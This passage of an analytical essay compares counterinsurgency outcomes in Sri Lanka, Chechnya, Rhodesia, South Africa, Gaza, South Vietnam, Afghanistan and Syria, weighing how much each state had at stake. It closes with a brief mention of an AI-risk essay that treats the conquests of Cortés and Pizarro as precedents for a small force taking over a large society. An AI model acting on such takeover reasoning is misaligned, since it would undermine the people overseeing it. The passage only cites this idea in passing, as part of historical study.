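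Alphonsus's *Inside An Elusive Defeat* reviews two theses that put more weight on the LTTE's failings. Peter Stafford Roberts interviewed former fighters and concluded that the LTTE's weaknesses mattered more than the government's strengths. He blamed Prabhakaran's isolation after Karuna's revolt and the death of his adviser Anton Balasingham, one of the few people who could tell him he was wrong. Stephen Battle, an American army officer, argued that money from Tamils abroad meant the LTTE no longer needed the goodwill of Tamils at home. By the early 2000s it was requiring every family to hand over a child. Dispersing among the population in 2009, as Maoist guerrillas would have done, would have required people willing to hide its fighters, which may explain why the LTTE didn't do it.

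Battle's argument is persuasive. Roberts's evidence is harder to assess, because he relied on a handful of anonymous interviews and closed archives, and had links to the Sri Lankan government. He also claimed that the balance of power stayed roughly the same throughout the war, which Alphonsus doubts and the army's growth contradicts. Manage (2012), a Sri Lankan lieutenant colonel, assumed the opposite in *Counterinsurgency Principles for Contemporary Internal Conflict*, that the government's strategy, and not the LTTE's behaviour, explained why the last phase differed from the earlier ones. Both the strategy and the LTTE's behaviour changed between 2002 and 2009, so neither thesis can show that the change it emphasises was enough to explain the outcome.

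Earlier governments deserve some of the credit. Alphonsus notes that the navy's ability to fight far from shore, the long-range patrols, several of the bans on the LTTE and the economic recovery that paid for the new army all began before Rajapaksa. The ceasefire, which Sinhalese nationalists denounced as surrender, gave the state time to recover, and the LTTE split during it.

### What stakes can explain

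The Sri Lankan state had about as much at stake in 2001, when it was losing, as in 2009, when it won, so its stakes cannot explain why the result changed. Unequal stakes do not explain the last war very well either, because the Tamil Tigers were also fighting for survival. Neither side would give up, and the state won because it could still replace its losses and the Tigers could not.

Stakes do help explain how much each opponent was prepared to bear, as the table shows. The last two figures for soldiers killed are approximate and come from the defence ministry's count of about 5,400 dead after July 2006 and Gotabaya Rajapaksa's figure of 23,000 since 1981.

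| | **India, 1987–1990** | **Sri Lanka, 1983–2002** | **Sri Lanka, 2006–2009** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers killed per million people at home** | About 1.4 | About 1,000 | About 270 |
| **Army's size as a share of the population** | Under 0.01% in Sri Lanka | About 0.6% by the end | About 1% by the end |
| **LTTE's main sources of arms** | Earlier Indian supplies, smuggling, and Colombo | Smuggling by sea and captured weapons | Stocks, after the navy sank its ships |
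| **How the stronger side's war ended** | Withdrawal | Ceasefire | Destruction of the LTTE |

Deaths per million exaggerate the difference, because 1,200 dead soldiers matter even in a country as large as India. Even so, Sri Lanka, with about a fiftieth of India's population, lost some fifteen times as many soldiers before it agreed to stop fighting. India also faced a much smaller LTTE than the one Sri Lanka beat.

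The state's stakes also explain why it fought a last campaign. Sri Lanka fought the LTTE in four separate wars and lost ground or settled for a truce in the first three. A state that could leave would probably have done so after losing Elephant Pass. Because Sri Lanka stayed, it was still fighting when Karuna defected and when the world turned against the LTTE. The likely explanation is that survival stakes kept the government trying and other factors decided which attempt succeeded.

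### The dead, and the argument about them

About 300,000 civilians were with the LTTE in its last territory. The government declared "no fire zones" for them and said it was carrying out a humanitarian rescue. It kept journalists away and expelled most aid organisations.

No one knows how many of these civilians died. Pinney reports the government's estimate that 9,000 people died in the final phase of the war, and a figure of 40,000 from a 2011 United Nations report. The panel of experts that wrote the UN report said it could not rule out a toll as high as 40,000. UN staff had counted 7,721 civilians killed by 13 May 2009, but they knew their count was incomplete, and it left out the last days of the war.

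According to UN News' *Panel of experts finds credible reports of war crimes*, the panel found credible allegations of war crimes by both sides. It accused the army of shelling the no-fire zones and hospitals and blocking food and medicine, and the LTTE of using civilians as shields, conscripting children and shooting people who tried to escape. Soldiers also killed a group of LTTE officials who, by several accounts, came out with white flags to surrender.

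According to The Diplomat's article, brutality explains little about the victory, because civilians made up 34 per cent of the dead over the whole war, compared with 61 per cent in Iraq. The comparison is weak, because most estimates of the war's total dead lie between 80,000 and 100,000. At 34 per cent, that would mean at most 34,000 civilians in 26 years, fewer than the UN panel thought possible for the final months alone. Brutality may not have been enough for victory, since the state had also been brutal when it was losing. But the LTTE was counting on civilian deaths to bring about a foreign intervention, and it lost its last chance because the government was willing to ignore those deaths.

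Opinion at home did not restrain the government either. IDSA's *UN Panel Report on Accountability in Sri Lanka* says that millions of Sri Lankans signed a petition against the UN panel's report and that almost all the Sinhalese parties condemned it. This resembles Mack's description of the British reaction to the bombing of Dresden. Fear and censorship also played a part. In January 2009, gunmen murdered Lasantha Wickrematunge, the editor of a newspaper critical of the Rajapaksas.

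Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, sent the panel's report to the Human Rights Council in September 2011, according to JURIST's *UN SG refers Sri Lanka war crimes report to rights body* (2011). In 2015, after Mahinda Rajapaksa lost power, Sri Lanka co-sponsored a resolution at the council that promised a special court with foreign judges. It never set up the court, and in 2020, with Gotabaya Rajapaksa as president, it withdrew its support for the resolution. The council responded in 2021 by having the UN human rights office collect and preserve evidence for future trials.

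Other countries have punished a few individuals. Canada sanctioned both Rajapaksa brothers in 2023, and in March 2025 Britain sanctioned three former commanders and Karuna, who had become a government minister after changing sides. President Anura Kumara Dissanayake, elected in 2024 from outside the old ruling parties, has promised investigations by Sri Lankan institutions, but his government rejects the UN's evidence-gathering. The UN Human Rights Council renewed that work for two more years in October 2025. By the end of 2025 no Sri Lankan court had convicted a senior commander for what happened in the war's final months.

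## Why did Russia lose in Chechnya in 1996 and win after 1999?

Russia took less time than Sri Lanka to reverse its result. Within five years it started two wars in Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic of about a million people in the North Caucasus, against nearly the same opponents. It withdrew in 1996 after twenty months, then went back in 1999 and has kept Chechnya inside the Russian Federation ever since. Russia claimed Chechnya as its own territory throughout, so that claim cannot explain the different results.

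The Chechens had their own reasons to fear defeat. In 1944 Stalin deported all of them, along with the neighbouring Ingush, on a false charge of mass collaboration with Nazi Germany. According to *The Other Side of the COIN* (Meakins, 2017), about a third of them died during the round-up, the journey and the exile. Dzhokhar Dudayev, who declared Chechnya independent in 1991, spent his childhood in exile.

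### A war that most Russians did not want

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, invaded in December 1994, three years after Dudayev's declaration. By Meakins's account, Moscow feared that oil-rich Tatarstan and the other ethnic republics would follow if Chechnya left. This was a fear for the state's survival, at least within its existing borders. It was less plausible by the time of the invasion, because no other republic had broken away and Tatarstan had signed a treaty with Moscow.

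Russia's army was receiving 30 to 40 per cent of the money it needed to stay fit to fight. Most of its troops in Chechnya were conscripts, whom older soldiers routinely beat, and some soldiers sold weapons to the rebels. On New Year's Eve, Chechen fighters destroyed much of the armoured force that Russia had sent into Grozny, the capital.

Journalists worked on both sides of the front, and Russian television showed dead conscripts. In early 1995 VCIOM, then Russia's main independent pollster, found that about half of Russians wanted to withdraw and fewer than a third wanted to fight on. Groups of soldiers' mothers travelled to Chechnya to bring their sons home. In early 1996 Boris Nemtsov, a provincial governor, collected about a million signatures against the war.

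In June 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev took more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in Budyonnovsk, a Russian city outside Chechnya. Meakins cites an estimate that Basayev spent $9,000 on bribes to get there. Russian troops tried to storm the hospital and failed, and more than a hundred people died. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then negotiated with Basayev by telephone, partly on television, and agreed to a ceasefire and peace talks, after which Basayev returned home.

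Yeltsin was up for re-election in June 1996, and in February he said he would lose if he kept the troops in Chechnya. He signed a ceasefire in May, won in July and resumed the war. In August the rebels retook most of Grozny from a much larger garrison. A Russian general threatened to bomb the city, but Alexander Lebed, Yeltsin's new security chief, overruled him and signed an agreement at Khasavyurt. Russia withdrew its troops, and the two sides postponed any decision on Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. Like the Sri Lankan ceasefire of 2002, the agreement let the government stop fighting without formally giving up the land.

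The official count of Russian soldiers killed was about 5,500, or roughly 37 for every million Russians. That is about an eighth of the American rate in Vietnam, although soldiers' mothers believed the real death toll was much higher. Russia could have sent more men, but it left for political reasons much like those in Mack's account of distant powers, even though it considered Chechnya its own soil.

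### Dagestan and the apartment bombings

Aslan Maskhadov, the rebels' chief of staff, won Chechnya's presidential election in 1997 but could not control the other commanders, some of whom lived off kidnapping. In August 1999 Basayev and Khattab, a Saudi commander, led about 1,500 fighters into the neighboring Russian republic of Dagestan to found an Islamic state. Lyall (2009) notes in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* that they badly misjudged how much support they would find there. Russian and local forces soon drove them back.

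In September bombs destroyed apartment buildings in Moscow and two southern cities and killed about 300 people. Vladimir Putin, who had become prime minister in August, ordered air strikes and then a ground invasion.

Who planted the bombs is still disputed. Russian investigators said Khattab had paid for the attacks, and courts gave life sentences to several militants, mostly from other parts of the North Caucasus. Basayev and Khattab denied ordering them.

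Other people suspect the FSB, the domestic security service, which Putin had run until that August. On 22 September, residents of Ryazan found sacks and a detonator in the basement of their building, and a police test indicated RDX, a military explosive. The police traced the suspects, who turned out to be FSB agents. The FSB said it had been running a training exercise and the sacks held sugar. Parliament refused to investigate. Several people who looked into the case died, including Sergei Yushenkov, a member of parliament who was shot in 2003. Sergei Stepashin, Putin's predecessor as prime minister, later said the government had been planning a limited invasion since March 1999.

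Whether the Ryazan bomb was live is disputed, though Meakins writes that it was. The Ryazan incident and the refusal to investigate are good reasons to distrust the official account, but they do not establish who blew up the other buildings. Militants also had a motive, because Russian forces had begun attacking Islamist villages in Dagestan days before the first explosion. Scholars remain divided, with the historian John Dunlop blaming people inside the Russian state and Robert Bruce Ware, who studies Dagestan, blaming Islamists from that republic.

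If the FSB was responsible for the apartment bombings, the government created the danger because it wanted a war, and the higher stakes resulted from the decision to fight. But the raid on Dagestan was a real attack, and nobody disputes who led it. The government then exaggerated the threat. Small Wars Journal's *The Russian Counterinsurgency Operation in Chechnya Part 2* (2012) quotes Putin's claim that Russia was fighting international terrorism alone and that Europe ought to "fall on its knees" in thanks.

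The raid and the bombings could not have destroyed Russia, but they changed who felt threatened. In 1994 the government was worried about its borders. In the autumn of 1999 people in Moscow were organising night patrols to check their own basements, and many Russians came to see the war as a matter of personal safety.

### Support for the war did not last

Putin's approval rating rose from about 31 per cent in August 1999 to about 80 per cent in November. That winter, roughly two-thirds of the people VCIOM polled wanted to continue the military operation. By 2001 more people wanted peace talks than wanted to go on fighting. Support for the war recovered for a few months after Chechens took hostages in a Moscow theatre in October 2002, but in 2003 around six in ten Russians again favoured talks.

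Russian losses were still heavy. On 28 February 2000 the interior minister announced that the military phase was nearly over, and within two days Chechen fighters killed 84 paratroopers in a single battle. According to Small Wars Journal, more than 4,730 Russian servicemen died between August 1999 and December 2002, and at least 100 a month died in 2003. By then Russia had probably lost as many soldiers as in the whole first war. The monthly death rate was lower, at about 115 compared with about 275 in the first war, which may have made the losses easier to ignore.

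So neither lower losses nor lasting public support explains why Russia stayed. Putin had built his career on the war, and he was much less vulnerable to voters than Yeltsin had been. He won re-election in March 2004 with 71 per cent of the official vote, although most Russians disagreed with him about negotiating. Opposition to the war was broad but weak, as it was in Britain over Northern Ireland, and no strong Russian party campaigned against the war.

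The government also responded differently to hostage-taking. In the Moscow theatre the militants demanded withdrawal, and the security forces pumped in gas that killed as many as 130 hostages. In September 2004 militants seized a school in Beslan, in North Ossetia, and more than 300 people died in the siege, many of them children. Basayev claimed responsibility for both attacks, but neither won the concessions he had gained at Budyonnovsk. Meakins says the attacks hardened Russian attitudes, but the polls support this only for the months after the theatre siege.

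### Press control and firepower

The Russian state controlled news of the second war far more tightly than news of the first. It kept most journalists and aid groups away from the fighting, and officials understated losses and denied atrocities. *Counterinsurgency in a Non-Democratic State* (Zhukov 2011) argues that in the first war a pervasive press had publicised the worst abuses, which helped Yeltsin's opponents, so the government did not seriously consider methods such as mass sweeps of villages. The last claim goes too far, since Russian troops swept the village of Samashki in April 1995 and killed about a hundred civilians.

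Press control probably did more to keep discontent from becoming organised opposition than to build support for the war. It does not explain the initial enthusiasm well, because Russia's main private television channel, NTV, stayed independent until a state-controlled company took it over in April 2001. It did not preserve that enthusiasm either, as opinion turned against the war around the time the state was tightening its hold on television.

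Heavier firepower has a similar problem as an explanation, because Russia had already bombarded Grozny in the first war. In the second it used more artillery and bombing before sending in infantry, and Meakins cites an estimate that the bombardment destroyed up to 80 per cent of the city's high-rise buildings and half its homes. This kept Russian soldiers out of street fighting and helped push the rebels into the mountains by spring 2000, but it was not necessarily a sign of greater resolve. Zhukov found that Russian and Soviet forces relied on indiscriminate shelling where they were weak and lacked local support, and used mass repression such as deportation where they were strong.

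Most scholars had thought that shelling civilians creates more insurgents than it deters. Lyall tested this by studying 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near Chechen settlements between June 2000 and December 2005. Gunners at the Shali base, who fired 71 per cent of them, followed a doctrine of firing at random times to make movement dangerous. Lyall attributed the rest, fired from the Khankala base, mainly to accidents and drunken crews. Gunners at neither base seemed to target particular villages, so he treated the strikes as close to random. Shells hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range at least once.

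For each strike, he paired the shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar in population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a garrison, recent insurgent attacks, recent sweeps and other respects. He then counted insurgent attacks in the ninety days before and after each strike.

| | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shelled villages** | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
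| **Matched villages** | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks in the shelled villages therefore fell by 0.51 more than in the others, a reduction of about 24 per cent. Lyall looked for signs that the insurgents had moved to neighbouring villages and found none. Strikes that killed people were not followed by more attacks. The shelling killed at least 265 people.

The political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that the shelling was random. Lyall matched villages on earlier attacks and sweeps, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because Russian officers may have known things about a village that he could not record. The comparison would also miss any effect that spread across all of Chechnya. If news of the shelling made people everywhere more willing to fight, attacks would have risen in both shelled and unshelled villages, and the difference between them would have stayed the same.

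Lyall warned against using a ninety-day effect to explain how a war ended. He also could not say whether gentler methods would have worked better, since Russia did not try to win over the population. And the study cannot show whether Russia was more determined after 1999, because the same government, with the same stakes, was fighting in all these villages.

Zhukov's later research suggests that violence can suppress a rebellion, but that moderate repression is not a good policy. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, he analysed 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, then checked the pattern against data from 71 other countries. Governments did worst when they used enough force to turn the population against them but not enough to control it. Russia may have done this in its first war.

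### Chechens against Chechens

In the first war, nationalists and Islamists fought Russia together. Akhmad Kadyrov, later the chief mufti of Chechnya, declared a jihad against Russia. By 1999 he had become an enemy of the Salafists, hardline Islamists like Khattab who rejected Chechnya's Sufi traditions. He broke with Maskhadov after the raid on Dagestan and helped hand Gudermes, Chechnya's second-largest city, to the Russian army. The Yamadayev brothers, who led another powerful armed family, changed sides about the same time. Like Karuna's revolt in Sri Lanka, the split grew out of quarrels inside the movement, and the government exploited it.

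Putin put Kadyrov in charge of Chechnya in 2000. His militia, the Kadyrovtsy, became Russia's main proxy force of local fighters. Meakins reports that about 70 per cent of them were former rebels. Many joined because it was the only reliable way to stay alive. The militia tortured and killed young men who refused, and it threatened their families.

Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, measured the effect of the change in personnel by comparing sweeps by pro-Russian Chechen units with similar sweeps by Russian units alone between 2000 and 2005. In a sweep, soldiers sealed off a village and searched it for insurgents. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent after sweeps by the Chechen units, relative to the Russian ones. Meakins reports from the same research that a civilian died in 25 per cent of the Russian sweeps and 11.7 per cent of the Chechen ones.

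Lyall tentatively suggests that Chechen soldiers belonged to the same networks as the villagers, so they could identify insurgents and make threats that people believed. Former rebels also knew how the rebels worked. This helps explain why residents could fear the Kadyrovtsy more than the Russians, even though the Kadyrovtsy killed fewer people per sweep. Meakins quotes one resident who thought them more dangerous because they knew so much about each family.

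Like the shelling study, this research compares methods within one war, so it cannot show how much the war mattered to Moscow. But it suggests a way to fight with less resolve. The deaths of Chechens fighting for Russia caused little political trouble in Moscow, and the new units let Russian soldiers do less of the dangerous work. The United States had also relied heavily on local soldiers in South Vietnam, but it cut its aid after withdrawing, and the South fell. Russia, by contrast, stayed next door and kept funding its Chechen allies.

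The proxies took over most of the fighting from about 2003, three years after Russian troops had captured the cities, so they did not win the war on their own. By Lyall's figures, rebel numbers fell from 10,000–12,000 at the start of the war to 500–750 active fighters by 2005. Meakins cites 1,600–1,800 for 2006, but on either count the rebels had lost more than four-fifths of their strength.

The rebels who remained were increasingly Islamist. A 2015 study by Zhukov and Monica Duffy Toft, which PoliSciData summarises, found that force aimed at particular people suppressed nationalist groups in the North Caucasus but not Islamist ones, because nationalists depended more on local support. In 2007 the rebel leader Doku Umarov replaced the goal of an independent Chechnya with that of an Islamic emirate across the region, and much of the violence moved to Dagestan and Ingushetia. Moscow declared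 its operation in Chechnya over in April 2009, but nearly 350 soldiers and police died in the North Caucasus that year, according to Small Wars Journal. Violence later fell sharply, and Meakins puts the region's deaths and injuries from the conflict at about 260 in 2015.

The split and the proxy force best explain how Russia held Chechnya after 2000. The shock of 1999 explains why Russia could begin a second war so soon after losing the first. Russia's political system allowed the government to keep fighting after the shock had worn off.

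### Russia's record since 1917

Zhukov counted Russian and Soviet victories over a much longer period and, according to Meakins, found that Russia defeated 18 of the 21 insurgencies it fought, or 86 per cent. Zhukov's own list has 24 conflicts since 1917, each with at least a hundred deaths on the government side. The total of 21 probably leaves out conflicts without a clear result by 2010, such as the fighting in Dagestan and Ingushetia. Only two of the 24 were fought abroad, in Afghanistan and Tajikistan.

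This supports the idea that states win when they fight at home for high stakes, but less strongly than it first appears. "Home" here includes western Ukraine, western Belarus and the three Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had only recently annexed and where insurgents thought they were fighting a foreign occupier. Eleven of the other conflicts began between 1918 and 1922, when the same new regime was crushing peasants, sailors and nationalists in quick succession, so they are hardly independent tests.

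Authoritarian rule made some methods possible. In February 1944 the Soviet secret police used 119,000 men to put 387,229 Chechens and 91,250 Ingush on trains in three days. No Russian government in the 1990s could have done this. Zhukov (2007), writing about the Soviet campaign in Ukraine, thought an authoritarian state had more freedom of action, but he left open how well its methods worked. Lyall's comparison of democracies and autocracies found no link between the type of government and the result, which is another reason for caution about attributing victory to authoritarian rule.

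The two clearest failures on the list are Afghanistan and the first Chechen war. The Soviet government in the Afghan war was authoritarian but fighting abroad, while the Russian government in Chechnya in 1994–1996 was fighting at home but had a free press and an election to win. This suggests Moscow did best when it fought close to home and controlled its own politics, but two defeats are too few to establish that. The effect of stakes is even harder to separate from that of proximity, because Moscow usually cared most about the rebellions closest to it.

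Zhukov's list also includes Chechen insurgencies in 1920–1932 and 1940–1944, both of which Moscow crushed. Chechens rebelled again when the central government weakened in the 1990s, so a victory on this list may mean only that the insurgents stopped fighting for a generation or two.

### The cost, and a settlement that depends on one family

Meakins cites an estimate of 35,000–50,000 war-related deaths in the first war, about 5 per cent of Chechnya's people. Lyall puts civilian deaths between 1999 and 2009 at 15,000–25,000, and forced disappearances at about 5,000. An article in Small Wars Journal reports a 2007 survey in which two-thirds of respondents never felt safe and a quarter had lost a close family member. The survey covered people displaced by the war, who had probably suffered more than the average Chechen, but the article applies some of the results to all Chechens.

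Rebels killed Akhmad Kadyrov with a bomb at a Victory Day parade in May 2004. His son Ramzan became president in 2007. The Yamadayev brothers still controlled the Vostok battalion, a Chechen unit under the Russian army's command, which Riddle describes as the strongest power base outside Ramzan's control. The army disbanded it in 2008, and gunmen killed two of the brothers within a year.

Moscow spent about $27 billion rebuilding Chechnya between 2000 and 2010. Kadyrov enforced his own version of Islam and kept an armed force of perhaps 10,000–30,000 men loyal to him personally. Human Rights Watch has documented attacks on the only human rights group still working on the ground there after the activist Natalia Estemirova was murdered in 2009. Small attacks on the security services still occur, and the authorities punish the attackers' relatives, according to Threatologist's *Performative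 brutality and collective punishment*. Meakins found it hard to say who had won, because Chechnya was legally part of Russia but "independent in all but name".

In September 2026 the election commission credited Kadyrov with 99.85 per cent of the vote for another term (Anews, *Putin-ally Kadyrov remains in power in Chechnya with 99.85% of vote*, 2026). The same article mentions recurring claims that he is seriously ill. He has been promoting his son Adam, 18, as a successor. 24 Канал's *Дон-молодший*, a hostile Ukrainian profile, lists Adam's posts, including secretary of Chechnya's Security Council and head of his father's bodyguard. Russian law requires the head of a republic to be at least 30, so if Kadyrov dies soon, Moscow will have to change the law, appoint a caretaker or choose someone outside the family.

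## When have defenders fighting for survival lost anyway?

Sri Lanka and Russia both eventually won, so we can't infer from them how often a government wins when it believes its survival is at stake. In 1975 Mack expected the settler regimes in Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel to be formidable because their people were fighting for their own future. The regimes in Rhodesia and South Africa have since given up power. Other governments with just as much to lose have collapsed within weeks, against enemies with fewer soldiers and far less equipment.

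### The three settler regimes

In the mid-1970s about 270,000 whites ruled some six million Africans in Rhodesia. Their army rarely lost a battle, but in 1975 Portugal left Mozambique, which let guerrillas cross Rhodesia's long eastern border. South Africa was then Rhodesia's only friendly neighbour, and it supplied fuel, ammunition and helicopter crews. In March 1976 the prime minister, Ian Smith, said Rhodesia would not have majority rule "in a thousand years". South Africa wanted better relations with black African states, so it slowed its deliveries and withdrew helicopter crews. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, also put pressure on Smith. In September Smith agreed to majority rule within two years.

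Smith first tried a settlement with African leaders who did not control the guerrillas, and the war went on. More than 10,000 whites a year were leaving, and by 1979 the government was calling up men in their fifties. At a conference in London late that year, the parties agreed on a new constitution, and the guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe won the 1980 election. The constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites and protected their land from forced purchase for ten years. White rule ended, but whites could stay on those terms or move to South Africa or Britain.

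South Africa is harder to explain with Mack's argument. Most of its roughly five million whites had no other country to go to, and it had the strongest army in the region and six nuclear bombs. The armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, never came close to defeating that army. But black townships were in revolt from 1984, foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the economy depended on black workers. The fall of communism in eastern Europe also made the ANC, which was allied with the South African Communist Party, look less dangerous. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, and in 1992 about 69 per cent of white voters approved the negotiations that followed.

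Mack had thought regimes fighting for survival would argue only about how to fight. South Africa's leaders found they could lose power without losing everything else. The settlement gave de Klerk's party a share in government after the 1994 election and protected property and civil servants' jobs. Many whites who had believed their survival depended on white rule changed their minds.

Israel has not lost, but its war in Gaza gives an idea of how much a state will bear when it thinks its existence is in danger. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the response a second war of independence. Israel has fewer than ten million people, but it called up about 300,000 reservists and spent almost 9 per cent of its national output on the military in 2024. More than 900 of its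 soldiers had died on all fronts by the ceasefire of October 2025, about a third of them on the first day.

Mack expected almost no restraint on the use of force, and the destruction of Gaza largely supports this. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the population. A United Nations commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. Mack also expected that people would not question whether to fight, but by 2025 polls regularly found that most Israelis wanted to end the war in exchange for the hostages. Netanyahu's coalition partners threatened to bring down his government if he ended it.

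Israel killed most of Hamas's commanders, but its army rescued only eight hostages alive, and most of the others came home through negotiated deals. The ceasefire followed pressure from President Donald Trump, whose country supplies about two-thirds of Israel's imported arms. In early 2026 Israeli troops still held about half of Gaza. Hamas had not disarmed, and it controlled most of the rest, where nearly all Gazans lived. This result fits Sullivan's distinction between brute force and compliance, because Israel could destroy Hamas's units more easily than it could make Hamas give up its weapons.

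### South Vietnam, 1975

A weak government that relies on a foreign patron may be fighting for survival while its patron has very little at stake. When American troops left in 1973, South Vietnam had about a million men under arms, counting its militias, and one of the largest air forces in the world. North Vietnam had far fewer soldiers in the South. Nixon had also privately promised President Nguyen Van Thieu in writing that the United States would respond with full force if Hanoi broke the peace agreement.

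Nixon resigned in August 1974, and Congress cut military aid to South Vietnam to about a third of its level two years earlier. South Vietnamese units began to ration shells and fuel. In January 1975 the North Vietnamese captured Phuoc Long province. The United States did not send bombers, and Hanoi's leaders concluded that they could attack on a larger scale.

In March 1975 North Vietnamese forces took Ban Me Thuot, in the Central Highlands, and President Thieu ordered his army to abandon most of the region with almost no preparation. Soldiers' families lived near the bases, so many men left their units to rescue them, and troops and civilians fled together along one bad road. About 60,000 troops set out and roughly a third reached the coast. At Da Nang, the second-largest city, soldiers fought for places on the last ships and aircraft. Some of the army still fought, and one division held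 the town of Xuan Loc for nearly two weeks in April. Saigon fell on 30 April, five days after Thieu flew out.

The South Vietnamese did care about the outcome. Their army had been losing tens of thousands of men a year. The retreat made each soldier choose between his unit and his family when he could no longer be sure the unit would exist a week later.

### Afghanistan: two outcomes in one war

The United States and the Afghan Republic fought the Taliban together, but with very different stakes. The war killed about 2,460 American service members in twenty years, or about seven for every million Americans. It killed roughly 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police, or well over 1,500 for every million Afghans. Like India in Sri Lanka, the United States left a war that no longer seemed worth the trouble. Presidents of both parties supported leaving, though no mass movement forced them to. In February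 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors, in talks that excluded the Afghan government.

The Afghan Republic's forces had 300,000 members on paper, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, but the payroll included invented names. The United States had given them more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft since 2002, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. But it had modelled the force on its own military, and nobody expected the Afghan air force to sustain itself before 2030. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, then far fewer after the US-Taliban agreement. When the maintenance contractors left in 2021, 60 per cent of the Black Hawk helicopters were grounded within months, according to Air University's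 *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*. Ammunition and food mostly had to travel by air, so many units ran short of both.

The Republic's leaders did not prepare for this because they did not believe that the Americans would leave. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) attributes some of that disbelief to years of contradictory American statements. It also describes how President Ashraf Ghani relied on a small circle of loyalists and knew little about conditions in the country. On 1 August 2021 he announced a plan to turn the war around in six months, but he fled two weeks later.

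General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army corps in Helmand, told SIGAR that the average Afghan soldier had switched to "survival mode" much earlier, after the agreement, and become open to deals. The Taliban offered surrendering soldiers a safe return home, a policy that a column in The Express Tribune calls *tasleem*. In May 2021 at least 200 soldiers surrendered at six bases in Baghlan province, and 26 more outposts and bases in other provinces gave up after private negotiations. News of each surrender made the next more likely. From 6 August the Taliban took 33 of the 34 provinces in ten days. Six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved by 15 August, when Ghani left. Pilots flew their aircraft abroad, some with their families on board. The Taliban kept most lower-ranking civil servants in their jobs.

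VOA says the Afghan army crumbled without significant resistance. John Sopko, the inspector general, said that Afghan soldiers "fought very hard to the end" but that their own government had abandoned them (Michigan Public, 2022). Sopko's account is fairer to the soldiers. In Takhar province, security forces and local militias fought for 40 days without reinforcements before the capital fell, and the corps in Helmand fought on for two days after Ghani fled. VOA's description fits several northern cities better, because they changed hands with little or no fighting.

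When Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, many observers expected President Mohammad Najibullah to fall within months, but he stayed in power for three years with Soviet money, fuel and weapons. He fell in April 1992, soon after the supplies stopped and a powerful militia commander changed sides. Unlike the Taliban in 2021, Najibullah's enemies were divided. Still, a government may survive the departure of its patron's troops if the supplies continue. The Afghan Republic that fell in 2021 had lost its patron's troops, most of its air support and its mechanics in little over a year.

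### Syria, 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government had already survived one long war. Many of its soldiers and militiamen came from his own Alawite minority, and tens of thousands of them died fighting for him. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, written during the final offensive, describes how such communities had joined pro-government militias out of a partly exaggerated and partly justified fear for their existence. On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled Idlib in the north-west, attacked with a force much smaller than the army. Aleppo fell in two days and Damascus on 8 December.

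When Assad's army collapsed in 2024, his foreign allies had left or were busy elsewhere. According to Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, Iranian advisers and allied militias had run much of the army's command. Many of the advisers had left after Israeli air strikes that spring, and most fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, went home in October. Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Chatham House's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024) remarked that observers had expected more of a fight even without these allies.

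There was reason to expect the Syrian army to resist the rebels in 2024. For eight days in early 2020, Turkish aircraft and artillery bombarded Syrian troops while Russia gave them little air cover. More than 400 died, but their lines largely held. By 2024, however, the army had decayed. Nearly 800 senior officers had died in combat between March 2011 and December 2013, so Russian advisers later told commanders to lead from the rear. When the rebels attacked, many senior commanders were far from the front, and each platoon had to decide for itself whether to stay.

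Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript, told Reuters that he earned about $40 a month at an outpost near Idlib. The outpost should have had nine men but had only three, because others had bribed their officers to let them go. When his commander phoned and told him to stand and fight, he put on civilian clothes and walked away. Soldiers who saw others leaving began to throw down their weapons too. Reuters could not verify his account, but other soldiers and officers described the same bribes and empty posts.

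It is harder to explain why the best-paid and most loyal units did not defend Damascus or the Alawite coast. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, thinks that Assad had broken an unspoken bargain with the Alawites by letting their living standards collapse after all they had lost for him. The commanders may have given up when they saw that Assad could no longer get foreign help. Sayigh made this early judgment two days after Damascus fell, but it fits what soldiers told Reuters. The regime still had a great deal at stake in 2024, but fewer of its supporters thought their own future depended on it.

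### The Aztecs and the Incas

The defenders in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru had their own armies and needed no patron, but they still lost. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of AI, uses these conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large society. He notes that he is not a historian, and attributes the victories to better technology and to the invaders' experience in making and breaking alliances, which the defenders lacked.

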